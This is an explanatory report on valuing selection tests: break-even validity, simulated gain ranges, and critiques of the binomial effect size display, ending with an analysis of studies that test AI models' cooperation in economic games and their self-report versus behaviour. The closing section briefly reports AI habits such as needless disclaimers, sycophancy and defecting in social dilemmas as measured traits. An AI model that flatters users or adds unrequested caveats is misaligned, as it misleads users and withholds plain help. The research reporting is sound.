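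Probation can make a test less valuable. In the package's example, the new procedure raises recruits' average performance by 0.15 standard deviations more than the old one does. Under the normal model, this advantage shrinks to about 0.10 among those who pass probation, because the old procedure lets in more poor performers, who are then dismissed. The new procedure also reduces dismissals from about 10 per 100 recruits to about 7, and the employer can count the savings.

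### Break-even validity

After all these checks the gain may still be uncertain by a factor of five or more. The employer may not need a precise figure, though, if it only wants to know whether to use the test. Sturman and Judge credit Boudreau with introducing break-even analysis for this purpose. Setting the gain in the basic model to zero and solving for r gives the *break-even validity*:

break-even r = C / (N × T × SDy × mean standard score of those selected)

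If the employer already has a selection procedure, this is the smallest *increase* in validity that covers the cost. For 300 places, 1,000 candidates and three years of service, the results are:

| Cost per candidate | SDy = $8,000 | SDy = $20,000 | SDy = $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| $500 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| $2,000 | 0.240 | 0.096 | 0.038 |

The three values of SDy are 16%, 40% and 100% of salary, roughly the spread among the methods for estimating it. At $50 per candidate, the test would need to raise validity by at most 0.006 to cover its cost, whichever value is used. Refused offers, tax and discounting would together increase that maximum only to about 0.013. Adding the test to an unstructured interview should raise validity by about 0.13, so the employer can use it without first settling on a value of SDy.

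Suppose the employer is considering an assessment centre, where candidates spend a day on exercises, at $2,000 each. With a validity of 0.29 and a correlation of 0.30 with the unstructured interview, it would add about 0.12 to the interview's validity. That is enough to cover the cost if SDy is $20,000, but only half of what is required if SDy is $8,000. Solving the equation for SDy gives a break-even point of about $16,000, or 32% of salary. The usual 40% rule puts SDy above that point, while the 20% that the National Research Council's committee preferred for routine jobs puts it below. This employer should therefore study how much performance varies in its own jobs before buying the assessment centre.

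An employer cannot use break-even validity to choose between two tests that both pass, and the figure is reliable only if C includes every relevant cost. Sackett and colleagues report that the average scores of Black and White candidates differ by 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive tests and by 0.23 in structured interviews. An employer that counts only the test's price leaves out the legal risk and loss of diversity that a large gap can cause.

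### Reporting a range by simulation

A simulation combines the uncertainties in the inputs into a single distribution of estimated gains. The analyst chooses a plausible distribution for each uncertain input, then repeatedly draws a value from each and calculates the gain.

Suppose the employer with 300 places wants to replace its unstructured interviews with the test. Its evidence for the test is a correlation of 0.30 among 100 people. It puts the validity of its interviews at 0.19, with a standard error of 0.05, and thinks there is a 90% chance that SDy is between $8,000 and $50,000. It expects 30% of candidates to refuse at random, and it applies the tax and discount rates used above. In R, the calculation is:

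```r
set.seed(1)
n     <- 100000
r_new <- tanh(rnorm(n, atanh(0.30), 1 / sqrt(97)))
r_old <- rnorm(n, 0.19, 0.05)
sdy   <- exp(rnorm(n, log(20000), 0.557))
years <- 0.75 * sum(1 / 1.08^(1:3))
gain  <- 300 * years * (r_new - r_old) * sdy * 0.916 - 50000
quantile(gain, c(0.05, 0.50, 0.95))
mean(gain < 0)
```

The median gain is about $1 million, compared with the initial estimate of $6.3 million. The middle 90% of results range from a loss of about $750,000 to a gain of a little over $4 million, and about 16% are losses. The employer should report the median, the range and the share of losses, along with its assumptions. The simulation does not cover uncertainty about inputs it holds fixed, such as length of service. If two inputs tend to rise together, the analyst has to sample them jointly.

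Most of the losing results come from draws in which the test is less valid than the interviews it replaces. The break-even increase in validity is tiny, but a study of 100 people leaves real doubt about whether there is any increase. Using the test alongside the interviews rather than in place of them would avoid much of this risk.

Rerunning the simulation with one input fixed shows which uncertainty matters most to the decision. Fixing SDy at $20,000 narrows the range of gains but leaves the chance of a loss at about 16%. Fixing the test's validity at 0.30 cuts that chance to about 2%. If the employer can afford only one more study, it should estimate the test's validity again with a larger group.

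## Reporting the result: the binomial effect size display and its alternatives

An analyst who estimates that a test will gain about $1 million, with a 16% chance of a loss, still has to explain this to the people who approve the budget. Many of them won't know what a correlation is, and r² can mislead those who do. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, illustrate this with a coin game. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The winnings correlate 0.447 with the nickel's result and 0.894 with the dime's. Squaring these correlations gives 20% and 80%, so the dime seems to matter four times as much as the nickel, although it is worth only twice as much.

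Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin proposed the binomial effect size display in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (1982). They wanted a format that researchers could easily calculate and lay readers could understand. Their example was psychotherapy, whose average effect was r = 0.32. Squaring r shows that psychotherapy explains only 10% of the variance, but the display presents the same effect as a rise in the success rate from 34% to 66%.

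### How the display works

The analyst imagines 200 people, of whom half receive the treatment and half improve. The success rate is 50% plus half of r in the treated group, and 50% minus half of r in the other. For r = 0.32 the table is:

| | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy (100) | 66 | 34 |
| No psychotherapy (100) | 34 | 66 |

The rule comes from the formula for *phi*, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD) to Present the Magnitude*, reproduce a derivation by Robert Strahan. Let a be the number of treated people who improve. Every row and column adds up to 100, so a untreated people fail to improve, and each of the other two cells holds 100 − a. Then

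phi = (a² − (100 − a)²) / 100² = a/50 − 1

Setting phi equal to r and solving for a gives a = 50 + 50r, so the two success rates differ by r.

The binomial effect size display is exact if both variables are yes-or-no, the two groups are the same size, and half of the people overall succeed. Few studies meet all three conditions.

### The aspirin trial

Rosenthal (1990) applied the display to a trial in which physicians took either aspirin or a placebo. In the trial, 104 of the 11,037 who took aspirin had heart attacks, compared with 189 of the 11,034 who took the placebo. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was 0.034, and its square was 0.0011.

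| | Aspirin | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in the trial | 0.94% | 1.71% | 0.77 points |
| Heart attacks in the display | 48.3% | 51.7% | 3.4 points |

The display overstates the absolute benefit more than fourfold. In the trial, about 130 physicians had to take aspirin to prevent one heart attack, while the display implies about 29. Yet it understates the proportional benefit, showing a cut of about 7% in the rate of heart attacks when aspirin actually cut it by 45%.

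Both errors arise because heart attacks were rare. In any two-by-two table,

difference in rates = phi × √(b(1 − b) / (g(1 − g)))

where b is the share of all people who have the outcome and g is the share who are in the first group. In the trial g was 0.50 and b was 0.0133, so the square root is 0.23 and the difference is 0.23 × 0.034, or about 0.8 percentage points. The square root equals 1 when both shares are 50%, which is what the display assumes.

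Funder and Ozer cite the trial to show how much a tiny correlation can matter, and write that the correlation implied the prevention of 85 heart attacks. That number is right, but it comes from subtracting 104 from 189 and can't be worked out from the correlation alone. Applying the display's 3.4 points to 11,034 physicians would give about 375.

### Why 0.30 should read as 60% against 40%

In personnel selection, the base rate is often near 50%, so rarity is less of a problem. But the display can still be inaccurate because test scores and performance both vary by degree. Suppose an employer splits candidates at the median test score and counts anyone who performs above the median as a success. Both margins are even, as the display requires. At r = 0.30, about 60% of the higher-scoring candidates and 40% of the lower-scoring candidates succeed, whereas the display gives 65% and 35%.

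To see why, write performance as

Y = r·X + √(1 − r²)·E

where X is the standard score on the test and E is everything else that affects performance, unrelated to X and also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Plot each candidate as a point, with X across and E upwards. The points form a round cloud, so every direction from its centre is equally likely. The candidates with above-average test scores fill the right half of the circle. Those with above-average performance fill another half, and the angle between the two halves depends on r. If r is zero, the halves overlap in a quarter of the circle, an angle of π/2. A positive r widens the overlap by the angle whose sine is r, written arcsin(r). Dividing the overlap by the angle of a half circle, π, gives the share of high scorers who succeed:

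success rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.30, arcsin(r) is 0.305, and the success rate is 59.7% among high scorers and 40.3% among low scorers. The Taylor–Russell table for a base rate and selection ratio of 50% gives the same rate for high scorers, rounded to 60%, because it uses the same normal model.

The display's formula is correct for phi, but the user has entered the correlation between the unsplit measurements. Splitting both measurements at the median discards the differences within each half, which lowers the correlation from 0.30 to 0.19. Entering 0.19 in the display gives the right answer. Funder and Ozer offer a shortcut that needs no trigonometry: adding a third of the original r to 50%, rather than half of r.

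The error is smaller when only one of the variables varies by degree, as when researchers compare treated and untreated patients on a scale of symptoms. If the two groups are equal in size and the outcome is normal within each, the share of treated patients who do better than the overall median is Φ(r/√(1 − r²)). For psychotherapy, with r = 0.32, that is 63%, not 66%. The success rates in the better group are:

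| r | Display | Treatment with a graded outcome | Two graded measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 55% | 54% | 53% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| 0.30 | 65% | 62% | 60% |
| 0.40 | 70% | 67% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 72% | 67% |

For two graded measurements, the display overstates the gain over 50% by 50% to 57% across this range.

The display can overstate or understate success rates when the selection ratio or base rate is not 50%. With a base rate of 50% and a test with r = 0.30, an employer that accepts only the top 5% of candidates can expect 74% of its recruits to succeed, more than the display's 65%. The employer that takes 300 of its 1,000 candidates can expect 64%, which is close to 65% by coincidence, but 44% of the people it rejects would also have succeeded, more than the display's 35%.

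Funder and Ozer suggest combining the display with cost data to calculate the monetary value of a predictive test. This would be a serious mistake for a screen against rare failures. If 5% of candidates would fail and the employer rejects the lowest-scoring tenth, the display implies that 65% of those rejected would have failed. The screen would then save money even if a failure cost only about half as much as a wrongful rejection. In fact, about 12% of those rejected would have failed, so the screen saves money only if a failure costs more than seven times as much as a wrongful rejection.

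### Base rates and the defence of a standard scale

The correlation also changes with the base rate. McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, compare r with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Neuropsychological tests separate people with dementia from healthy people by a d of 1.87. If half the people tested have dementia, r is 0.68. If 10% do, r is 0.49, and at 3%, the rate McGrath and Meyer assume for the general population over 65, it is 0.30. The tests separate the two groups equally well at all three base rates, but the display would show 84% against 16% at a base rate of half and 65% against 35% at 3%.

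Another of their examples is a hopelessness scale used to predict suicide among psychiatric patients. About 1.3% of the patients killed themselves, and the correlation with the scale was only 0.077. The d was 0.73, which would give an r of 0.34 if half the patients had died. The display turns the first correlation into 54% against 46% and the second into 67% against 33%. Neither is close to the rates a doctor could use, which under a normal model would be about 2% in the higher-scoring half of patients and 0.6% in the lower-scoring half.

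Combining groups can raise the correlation above its value in either group alone. In a study that McGrath and Meyer describe, college students faked mental illness on the MMPI, some to support an insanity defence and others to get into hospital. Across eight indicators of faking, the average correlation was 0.39 for the first group and 0.49 for the second. When the researchers pooled the two groups, it rose to 0.54 because fakers now made up a larger share of the sample. The average d for the pooled group lay between the values for the separate groups, as one would expect.

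Several psychologists criticised the display on these grounds. Kenneth McGraw argued in 1991 that using an artificial case with the same correlation distorts the original data and misleads readers. In *An Evaluation of Rosenthal and Rubin's Binomial Effect Size Display*, Thompson and Schumacker (1997) concluded that the display suits only two-by-two tables, adds little to the raw percentages in them, and badly distorts effects when success rates are not near 50%. According to McGrath and Meyer, Rosenthal and Rubin had recommended the display as a general indicator of an effect's true size, however the yes-or-no variables were distributed, and Louis Hsu was among those who strongly criticised this argument in 2004.

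Rosenthal replied in 1991 that the display is a standard format for showing a correlation, so it is appropriate wherever a correlation is. Randolph and Edmondson report that he conceded that the relative risk or the raw difference in proportions was a better measure for very uneven tables. But he pointed out that relative risks and odds ratios can vary widely among tables with the same correlation.

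This is a reasonable defence of the display as a scale, because two correlations shown this way keep their proper ratio, which they lose when squared. But Rosenthal, one of its inventors, also used it as a forecast. In 1990 he described an r of 0.04 as a 4% decrease in heart attacks and invited readers to imagine being among the four people in 100 who survive because of it.

Randolph and Edmondson recommend the binomial effect size display for results reported without raw counts, as in many meta-analyses. One of them had tried to explain such a result to people planning an after-school programme, who wanted to know what gains in achievement to expect. Nobody understood the average effect, a d of 0.13, until he showed them a display in which 53.5% of the pupils in the programme improved. This satisfied the audience but did not answer their question. The 53.5% does not predict how many pupils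 will improve, since that also depends on how many would have improved without the programme. If achievement is normally distributed and the groups are the same size, a d of 0.13 means that about 52.6% of pupils in the programme would score above the overall median, compared with 47.4% of those outside it.

### Expectancy charts and plain counts

An *expectancy chart* gives the share of people who succeed in each band of test scores. Employers can make one from their own records or calculate it from the normal model. The one below uses the model with r = 0.30 and divides performance in three ways so that the result doesn't depend on a single cutoff between success and failure.

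| Test score | In the better half of performers | In the best fifth | In the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 67% | 33% | 10% |
| Second fifth | 57% | 24% | 15% |
| Middle fifth | 50% | 19% | 19% |
| Fourth fifth | 43% | 15% | 24% |
| Bottom fifth | 33% | 10% | 33% |

The chart shows both the strength and the weakness of the test. Someone in the top fifth of scores is more than three times as likely as someone in the bottom fifth to become one of the best performers, but two-thirds of the top scorers will not. A manager can also see the effect of lowering the cut-off, because each row describes the people who would be let in.

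A chart made from records requires no assumption about normal curves, but it requires many people. In a study of 100 employees, each fifth contains 20. If 13 of them succeed, the true rate for that band could plausibly be from 43% to 82%, and the rates in neighbouring bands may be in the wrong order by chance. With so few people, it is better to calculate the chart from the correlation and to state that it was calculated this way.

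Plain counts are easier to read when the decision is whether to use the test at all. Funder and Ozer recommend the "fact boxes" that the Harding Center for Risk Literacy produces for medical treatments. One compares 100 people with acute bronchitis who take an antibiotic with 100 who take a placebo or nothing. After 14 days, 32 of the antibiotic group still have a cough, compared with 51 of the other group, but 23 feel ill in other ways, such as nausea, compared with 19. Readers can weigh the benefit against the harm because both are given as numbers of people.

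The same format works for the employer with 1,000 candidates and 300 places:

| | Random choice | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits who succeed | 150 | 192 |
| Recruits who fail | 150 | 108 |
| Capable candidates turned away | 350 | 308 |
| Cost of testing | $0 | $50,000 |

If the employer already uses unstructured interviews with a validity of 0.19, the first column should show about 176 successes, and replacing the interviews with the test adds 16 successes instead of 42.

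### The better of two candidates

Someone choosing between two candidates may want to know how likely the higher scorer is to be the better performer. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived this probability from the correlation. He extended a measure that Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong had proposed in 1992 for comparing groups. In their example, a man chosen at random is taller than a woman chosen at random 92% of the time.

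Dunlap's formula, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, is the same as the one for the median split. If two candidates are drawn at random from the same pool, the difference between their test scores and the difference between their performances both average zero, follow normal curves and correlate r with each other. The chance that the higher scorer is the better performer therefore equals the chance that someone above average on one measure is above average on the other. At r = 0.30, that chance is again about 60%. Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, illustrates both readings with Karl Pearson's data on the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate 0.40. There is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's if Joe is taller than Sam, and the same chance that Joe's son is taller than average if Joe is.

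The 60% is an average over all possible pairs, but an employer with two candidates in front of it knows how far apart their scores are. For a gap of k standard deviations, the probability that the higher scorer performs better is

Φ(r·k / √(2(1 − r²)))

At r = 0.30, the higher scorer of two candidates has a 52% chance of performing better if their scores are 0.2 standard deviations apart, 59% if they are 1 apart and 67% if they are 2 apart. The employer should quote the figure for the actual gap. If the scores are close, almost any other evidence about the two people should count for more than the difference in scores.

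An employer with records can also calculate the share of pairs in which the higher scorer performed better, without assuming a normal curve. This shows how often the test ranks two people correctly, but not how much that matters, because a pair whose sales differ by $100 counts the same as a pair whose sales differ by $100,000.

### Benchmarks and effects that accumulate

Another way to explain a correlation is to compare it with familiar ones. Funder and Ozer give 0.11 for the effect of antihistamines on a runny nose and sneezing, 0.14 for the effect of drugs such as ibuprofen on pain, 0.26 for the tendency of men to weigh more than women, and 0.44 for the relationship between adults' height and weight. They also cite a survey of 708 average correlations from reviews in social and personality psychology. The mean was 0.19, and a quarter were above 0.29.

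They propose new labels based on comparisons like these. If the estimate is reliable, a correlation of 0.05 is very small, 0.10 is small, 0.20 is medium and 0.30 is large. They suspect that a correlation of 0.40 or more in psychology is usually a gross overestimate. The statistician Jacob Cohen had earlier called 0.10 small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large, while McGrath and Meyer prefer 0.10, 0.24 and 0.37. A correlation of 0.30 is therefore large by the new labels, medium by Cohen's, and between medium and large by McGrath and Meyer's. McGrath and Meyer also adjust their labels for the base rate. In the study of suicide, where 1.3% of patients died, 0.057 would be a medium correlation and 0.090 a large one, so the observed 0.077 is a fairly good result for an outcome so hard to predict.

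Labels such as "large" help researchers judge whether a finding is unusual, but they don't help an employer decide whether to use a test, because even a "large" correlation is worth almost nothing to an employer that has to hire nine out of ten candidates.

Funder and Ozer's stronger argument is that small effects can accumulate. They draw on a 1985 paper by Robert Abelson, who calculated that a baseball player's batting skill correlates only 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat. But a player has about 550 turns in a season, and over that many turns, skill makes a large difference. The correlation between a predictor and the average of n events is

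r·√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

where r is the predictor's correlation with one event and c is the correlation between the results of any two events. If skill is the only thing that links one turn at bat to another, c is r², or about 0.003, and the correlation between skill and the season's average is about 0.80.

A selection test is usually in a weaker position, because people differ in lasting ways that the test misses. Suppose a test correlates 0.05 with the result of a single sales call. If the test captured everything that makes some sellers consistently better than others, its correlation with average results over 550 calls would be 0.76. But if the results of any two calls by the same seller correlate 0.04, partly because of traits the test doesn't measure, the correlation over 550 calls is only 0.24. It can never exceed 0.25, however many calls the seller makes, because averaging over more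 calls reduces the effect of luck but not of the lasting differences the test misses.

An employer should also avoid counting accumulated effects twice. If a validity study compared test scores with a year's sales, the coefficient already includes the effects of hundreds of sales calls.

Funder and Ozer acknowledge that some effects level off or reverse, as when people get used to a repeated stimulus. They also point out that small correlations require large studies. Even with 400 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.10 just includes zero. Primbs and colleagues (2022) worry that arguments for taking small effects seriously could be used to justify any effect, and recommend judging effects in relative terms. An analyst who says that a small effect will accumulate should therefore say over how many events and show that the effect lasts.

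### What decision makers do with the figures

Personnel psychologists developed monetary utility analysis partly because they assumed managers would respond more to dollars than to correlations. Latham and Whyte (1994), in *The Futility of Utility Analysis*, tested this with 143 experienced managers, who judged a proposal to adopt a valid selection procedure. Managers who also saw a utility analysis were less supportive, although it showed a substantial net benefit. Whyte and Latham found a similar result in 1997 with 41 managers, even when an expert in utility analysis made the case for it.

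Carson, Becker and Henderson (1998), in *Is utility really futile?*, suspected that the drop in support that Latham and Whyte had reported came from how the utility information was presented. They rewrote the scenarios to make that information clearer, ran two studies with samples of 145 and 186, and did not find the drop. Managers found the new versions easier to understand, and the revised utility information made the proposal somewhat more acceptable, but ratings stayed low for all versions.

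The evidence gives little reason to expect utility figures to persuade managers, though it does not establish that the figures put them off. Sceptical managers are not necessarily wrong, since most of the $6.3 million gain estimated for the employer with 300 places disappears if that employer already interviews its candidates.

Brooks, Dalal and Nolan (2014), in *Are Common Language Effect Sizes Easier to Understand Than Traditional Effect Sizes?*, experimentally compared how people respond to traditional statistics such as r and r² and to formats such as the binomial effect size display and the pairwise probability. People found the newer formats easier to understand and more useful for judging training programmes. With these formats, they also rated the programmes as more effective and were willing to pay more for them.

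A higher price is an improvement only if people had been undervaluing the programmes. Readers who see r² probably do undervalue them, but the display can make readers overvalue them, because it exaggerates the difference between groups in most cases where the outcome is a matter of degree. Readers can also feel that they understand a figure when they don't. *Comprehension and Interpretation of Common Language Effect Size Displays* (2019), a dissertation at Bowling Green State University, measured four types of comprehension and found that the format affected only two.

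### Choosing a format

A reader deciding whether to use a test needs the expected numbers of successes and failures with and without it, calculated for the organisation's own candidates and its present way of choosing them. If there is a defensible estimate of SDy, the report should also give a range for the value in money. An expectancy chart suits questions about where to set the cut-off or what a particular score means, and the pairwise probability suits a choice between two people. If a study gives raw counts, the report should quote them.

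The binomial effect size display is best kept for comparing research findings reported without counts. Its label should say that it shows a hypothetical case in which half of all people succeed. If both measurements are continuous, the two success rates should be 0.50 plus and minus a third of r, rather than half of r.

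## What AI cooperation tests have been shown to predict

To put a value on an AI cooperation measure, a developer needs the correlation between models' scores on that measure and their later results on real work. Kumar and colleagues come closest to providing it. They scored models on economic games, had the same models carry out simulated research projects, and concluded that the game scores predicted the quality of the projects. But they report regression coefficients, which cannot be used in any of the formulas for the gain from selection.

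### Six games and 17,388 projects

The 41 open-weight models come from twelve families, including Llama and Qwen3, and range from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each game has ten players in two groups of five.

In the *weakest-link game*, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10, pays that amount, and receives twice the lowest effort anyone chose. Everyone does best if all choose 10, but a single player who chooses 0 leaves the others with a loss. In the *common-pool game*, each player takes up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, then the remainder triples and the players share it equally. A second version lets players pay to fine members of their own group for taking too much. In the *O-Ring game*, players withdraw units from a shared pool, at a cost to themselves, to improve their own part of a joint product. The game multiplies the quality of the parts, so one bad part ruins the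 group's product, just as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Every withdrawal also leaves less in the pool for both groups. The other two games are a public goods game and a *collective-risk game*, in which players must jointly contribute 100 tokens or risk losing their savings.

The projects use synthetic data on four problems: changes in animal populations, faults in industrial sensors, medical markers of response to treatment, and the mapping of natural resources. Four teams of two or three agents, all running on the same model, handle data, modelling, evaluation and writing in turn. They share one budget of between $0.50 and $10, and a project that runs out of money leaves an unfinished report. An AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, scores the reports on accuracy (whether the findings match the known facts), quality (how rigorous the analysis is) and completeness (how many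 of seven standard sections have real content).

Kumar and colleagues ran 17,388 projects in 3,473 combinations of model and conditions. They predicted each outcome from all six game scores at once, controlling for the conditions and for five features of the model: its size, whether it reasons at length before answering, and its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Each coefficient below is the change in an outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a one-standard-deviation increase in a game score.

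| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| O-Ring: units withdrawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common-pool: tokens taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Common-pool with fines: tokens taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods: given to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Collective-risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

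Every 95% interval excludes zero except the one for common-pool extraction and completeness, but only the O-Ring score is associated in the same direction with all three outcomes. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and lower in quality. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote reports that were higher in quality but less accurate and less complete. A developer therefore cannot expect a single ranking of models by cooperativeness to hold for all three outcomes. It first has to decide how much it values accuracy relative to completeness.

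### What the O-Ring score measures

Kumar and colleagues describe their most consistent result in two ways: conserving resources predicts success, and models that withdraw from joint production do worse. These claims are nearly opposite, because in this game a player contributes to production by withdrawing units from the pool.

If all ten players withdraw 5 units, production falls short of the target and each player loses 5. If they all withdraw 6, production just reaches the target and each ends up with 14. If they all withdraw 10, they still succeed, but each ends up with only 10. Someone who withdraws more than 6 therefore wastes their own money as well as the group's, which is not really greed, and someone who withdraws less can make the whole project fail. Distance from 6 would be a better measure of cooperation than the average withdrawal.

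The score may partly measure how well a model understands the rules. Some small models chose numbers near the maximum in several games. They took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool, made an effort of 9.9 to 10 in the weakest-link game, and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round in the collective-risk game, where an average of one each would have met the target. These models may just be picking large numbers, which looks selfish in the common-pool game and extremely cooperative in the weakest-link game. The controls for ability reduce this problem, but only to the extent that the benchmarks measure the same lack of understanding.

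There is also little evidence that cooperation explains the link between the games and the projects. Kumar and colleagues counted words and phrases in the teams' discussions for nine themes, including reciprocity, joint action and claiming credit. After they corrected for multiple tests, how cooperatively a model played did not significantly predict the counts for any theme. With 41 models, they could have missed a moderate relationship.

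### Why the coefficients are not validity coefficients

A validity coefficient compares all candidates on one predictor, whereas a coefficient in the table compares models that are alike on the other five games and on the five measures of ability and type. The second comparison is sometimes rather artificial.

The reported fit implies that completeness had a standard deviation of about 0.24 across the results, so the O-Ring coefficient of −0.232 is nearly one standard deviation. If the O-Ring score were unrelated to the other predictors, it would explain more than 90% of the variance in completeness, but all the predictors together explain only 29%. The predictors must therefore overlap heavily, with positive and negative terms cancelling each other out. A developer who looked only at the O-Ring score might find a much weaker relationship with completeness, or even a positive one.

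The two common-pool scores have the same problem. Their coefficients for quality, which only ranges from 0 to 1, are +0.651 and −0.520. Models that take a lot in one version probably take a lot in the other, and if so, both coefficients depend on small differences between two similar scores. For a model one standard deviation above average on both, the predicted change in quality is only +0.13. Kumar and colleagues take the contrast between the coefficients as evidence that sensitivity to punishment matters more than how much a model takes. They may be right, but overlap between the scores would weaken that evidence.

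Kumar and colleagues' main analysis uses the project results, along with the games, to estimate each model's underlying tendency in the games. A developer assessing a new model has no project results yet, so the second analysis, which estimates these tendencies from the games alone, is closer to real selection. In that analysis, the two common-pool coefficients for quality shrink to +0.418 and −0.261, and the predictors explain 41% of the variance in quality, down from 53%. The weakest-link coefficient for completeness shrinks from −0.096 to −0.022, and its interval includes zero. The O-Ring coefficients remain negative for all three outcomes.

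### Forty-one models, not 3,473 results

A model has the same game scores in every project, so running more projects with it adds no information about how game scores vary between models. The relevant sample is therefore 41 models, and arguably fewer, because models from the same family share much of their training.

Kumar and colleagues included a separate term for each family in their analysis of the games, and they say they included one for each model too. Neither appears in their equation for the projects or in the full list of coefficients in their appendix. The project analysis therefore treats 3,473 results as independent after accounting for the predictors, which makes the intervals too narrow.

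A rough correction multiplies each interval's width by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of results per model, here about 85, and ρ is the share of the unexplained variance that lies between models. If ρ is only 0.10, the intervals should be three times as wide. The interval for the weakest-link coefficient for accuracy would then run from about −0.015 to 0.053, which includes zero. The intervals for the O-Ring coefficients for quality and completeness would still exclude zero if they were five times as wide. These coefficients are therefore the most secure findings in the study, although their meaning is unclear.

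The number of predictors is a problem too. Six columns of random numbers would explain, on average, 15% of the variance among 41 models, a multiple correlation of nearly 0.4. An analyst has to test the game scores on models not used to fit the equation before treating a correlation of that size as real.

The results also come mostly from weaker models. The number of conditions per model ranges from 6 to 179, and the six models with the highest scores on MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test, account for about 3% of all conditions. A developer choosing among strong models is therefore relying mainly on evidence from models it is not considering.

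### Whether models differ enough to be worth ranking

Even a highly valid test cannot improve selection if every candidate gets the same score. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* suggests that cooperation is a more promising basis for selection than strategic skill. The study tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Their scores for coordination and strategic depth were close together, with standard deviations of 6% and 11% of the mean, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

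Some of this spread may come from differences in how the models were tested. The nine most capable models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, while the other 16 also played against one another. A model that reciprocates cooperation will score differently against different opponents. But a large difference remains when the opponent's last move was the same: after an opponent cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

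Models on a developer's shortlist may differ much less in their cooperation scores than models across the whole market. The four most capable Anthropic models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, so the test can hardly separate them. This narrower range of scores, known as range restriction, would also weaken the correlation. A validity of 0.30 across a varied set of models falls to about 0.03 among models whose scores vary one-tenth as much.

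Cooperation depended more on the provider than on a model's size, reasoning ability or generation, but choosing by provider without testing would be risky because behaviour also changed a great deal between generations. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash line, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. These shifts are a reason to test each new version, but they also mean a validity study can go out of date quickly.

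Whether models differ depends on the rules of the game. In *CoopEval* (2026), every modern model always defected in the basic social dilemmas, so those games could not help anyone choose between models. Rule changes to support cooperation altered behaviour, but by very different amounts.

A score also has to be repeatable. Kumar and colleagues found that about 20 simulations gave a stable estimate and that rewording the prompt made almost no difference. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that in the centipede game, where players take turns deciding whether to end the game by claiming the larger share of a pot, the choice of model mattered more than the type of game or prompt. However, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) cites research in which linguistic framing sometimes changed cooperation by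 about as much as switching models did. Developers should therefore run the games in the language and style in which the model will be used.

### Evidence from other tests of AI behaviour

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, noted that researchers had rarely examined whether results from structured tests carry over to real interactions with people. Most studies of this question use questionnaires in which a model describes itself, and the results are poor.

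Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reports true validity coefficients, calculated from one questionnaire score and one human-rating score per model for each trait. He wrote 300 questions about habits specific to AI models, such as adding needless disclaimers, and asked every model each one 30 times. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' answers to ordinary requests. The questionnaire had high internal consistency, but its correlation with the human ratings averaged only 0.09 across five traits. For caution, the trait with the most reliable human ratings, the correlation was −0.14.

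His results also suggest that AI judges can make a test look more valid than it is. On one trait, responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, though the difference was only just significant. Kumar and colleagues also used an AI judge to measure outcomes. Its ratings correlated with a second AI judge's at 0.88 for quality, 0.83 for completeness and 0.59 for accuracy. Two experts also rated 50 reports, and the judge's ratings differed from theirs by an average of 0.68 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. These checks show that the judge measures something real, but they don't rule out a bias towards the style of certain models.

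Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used 345,667 records of what agents did, covering 80 models, to derive six behavioural traits, such as how much an agent plans. The traits' correlations with the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire averaged 0.11, ignoring sign. With 80 models, unrelated scores would average about 0.09 by chance. The traits were fairly stable from task to task, partly because Zhao and colleagues kept only features that passed a consistency test. They also excluded records of several agents working together, so the traits don't cover cooperation directly.

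Other studies have also found that self-reports predict AI behaviour weakly or inconsistently. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), self-reported traits did not consistently predict behaviour in five tasks. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality had negative or weak positive correlations with behaviour in related tasks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) had more encouraging results when detailed questions were asked in the same session as the task. Self-reports then predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs. When the questions came in a separate session, as they always do in a selection test, the link disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but survived for some other behaviours.

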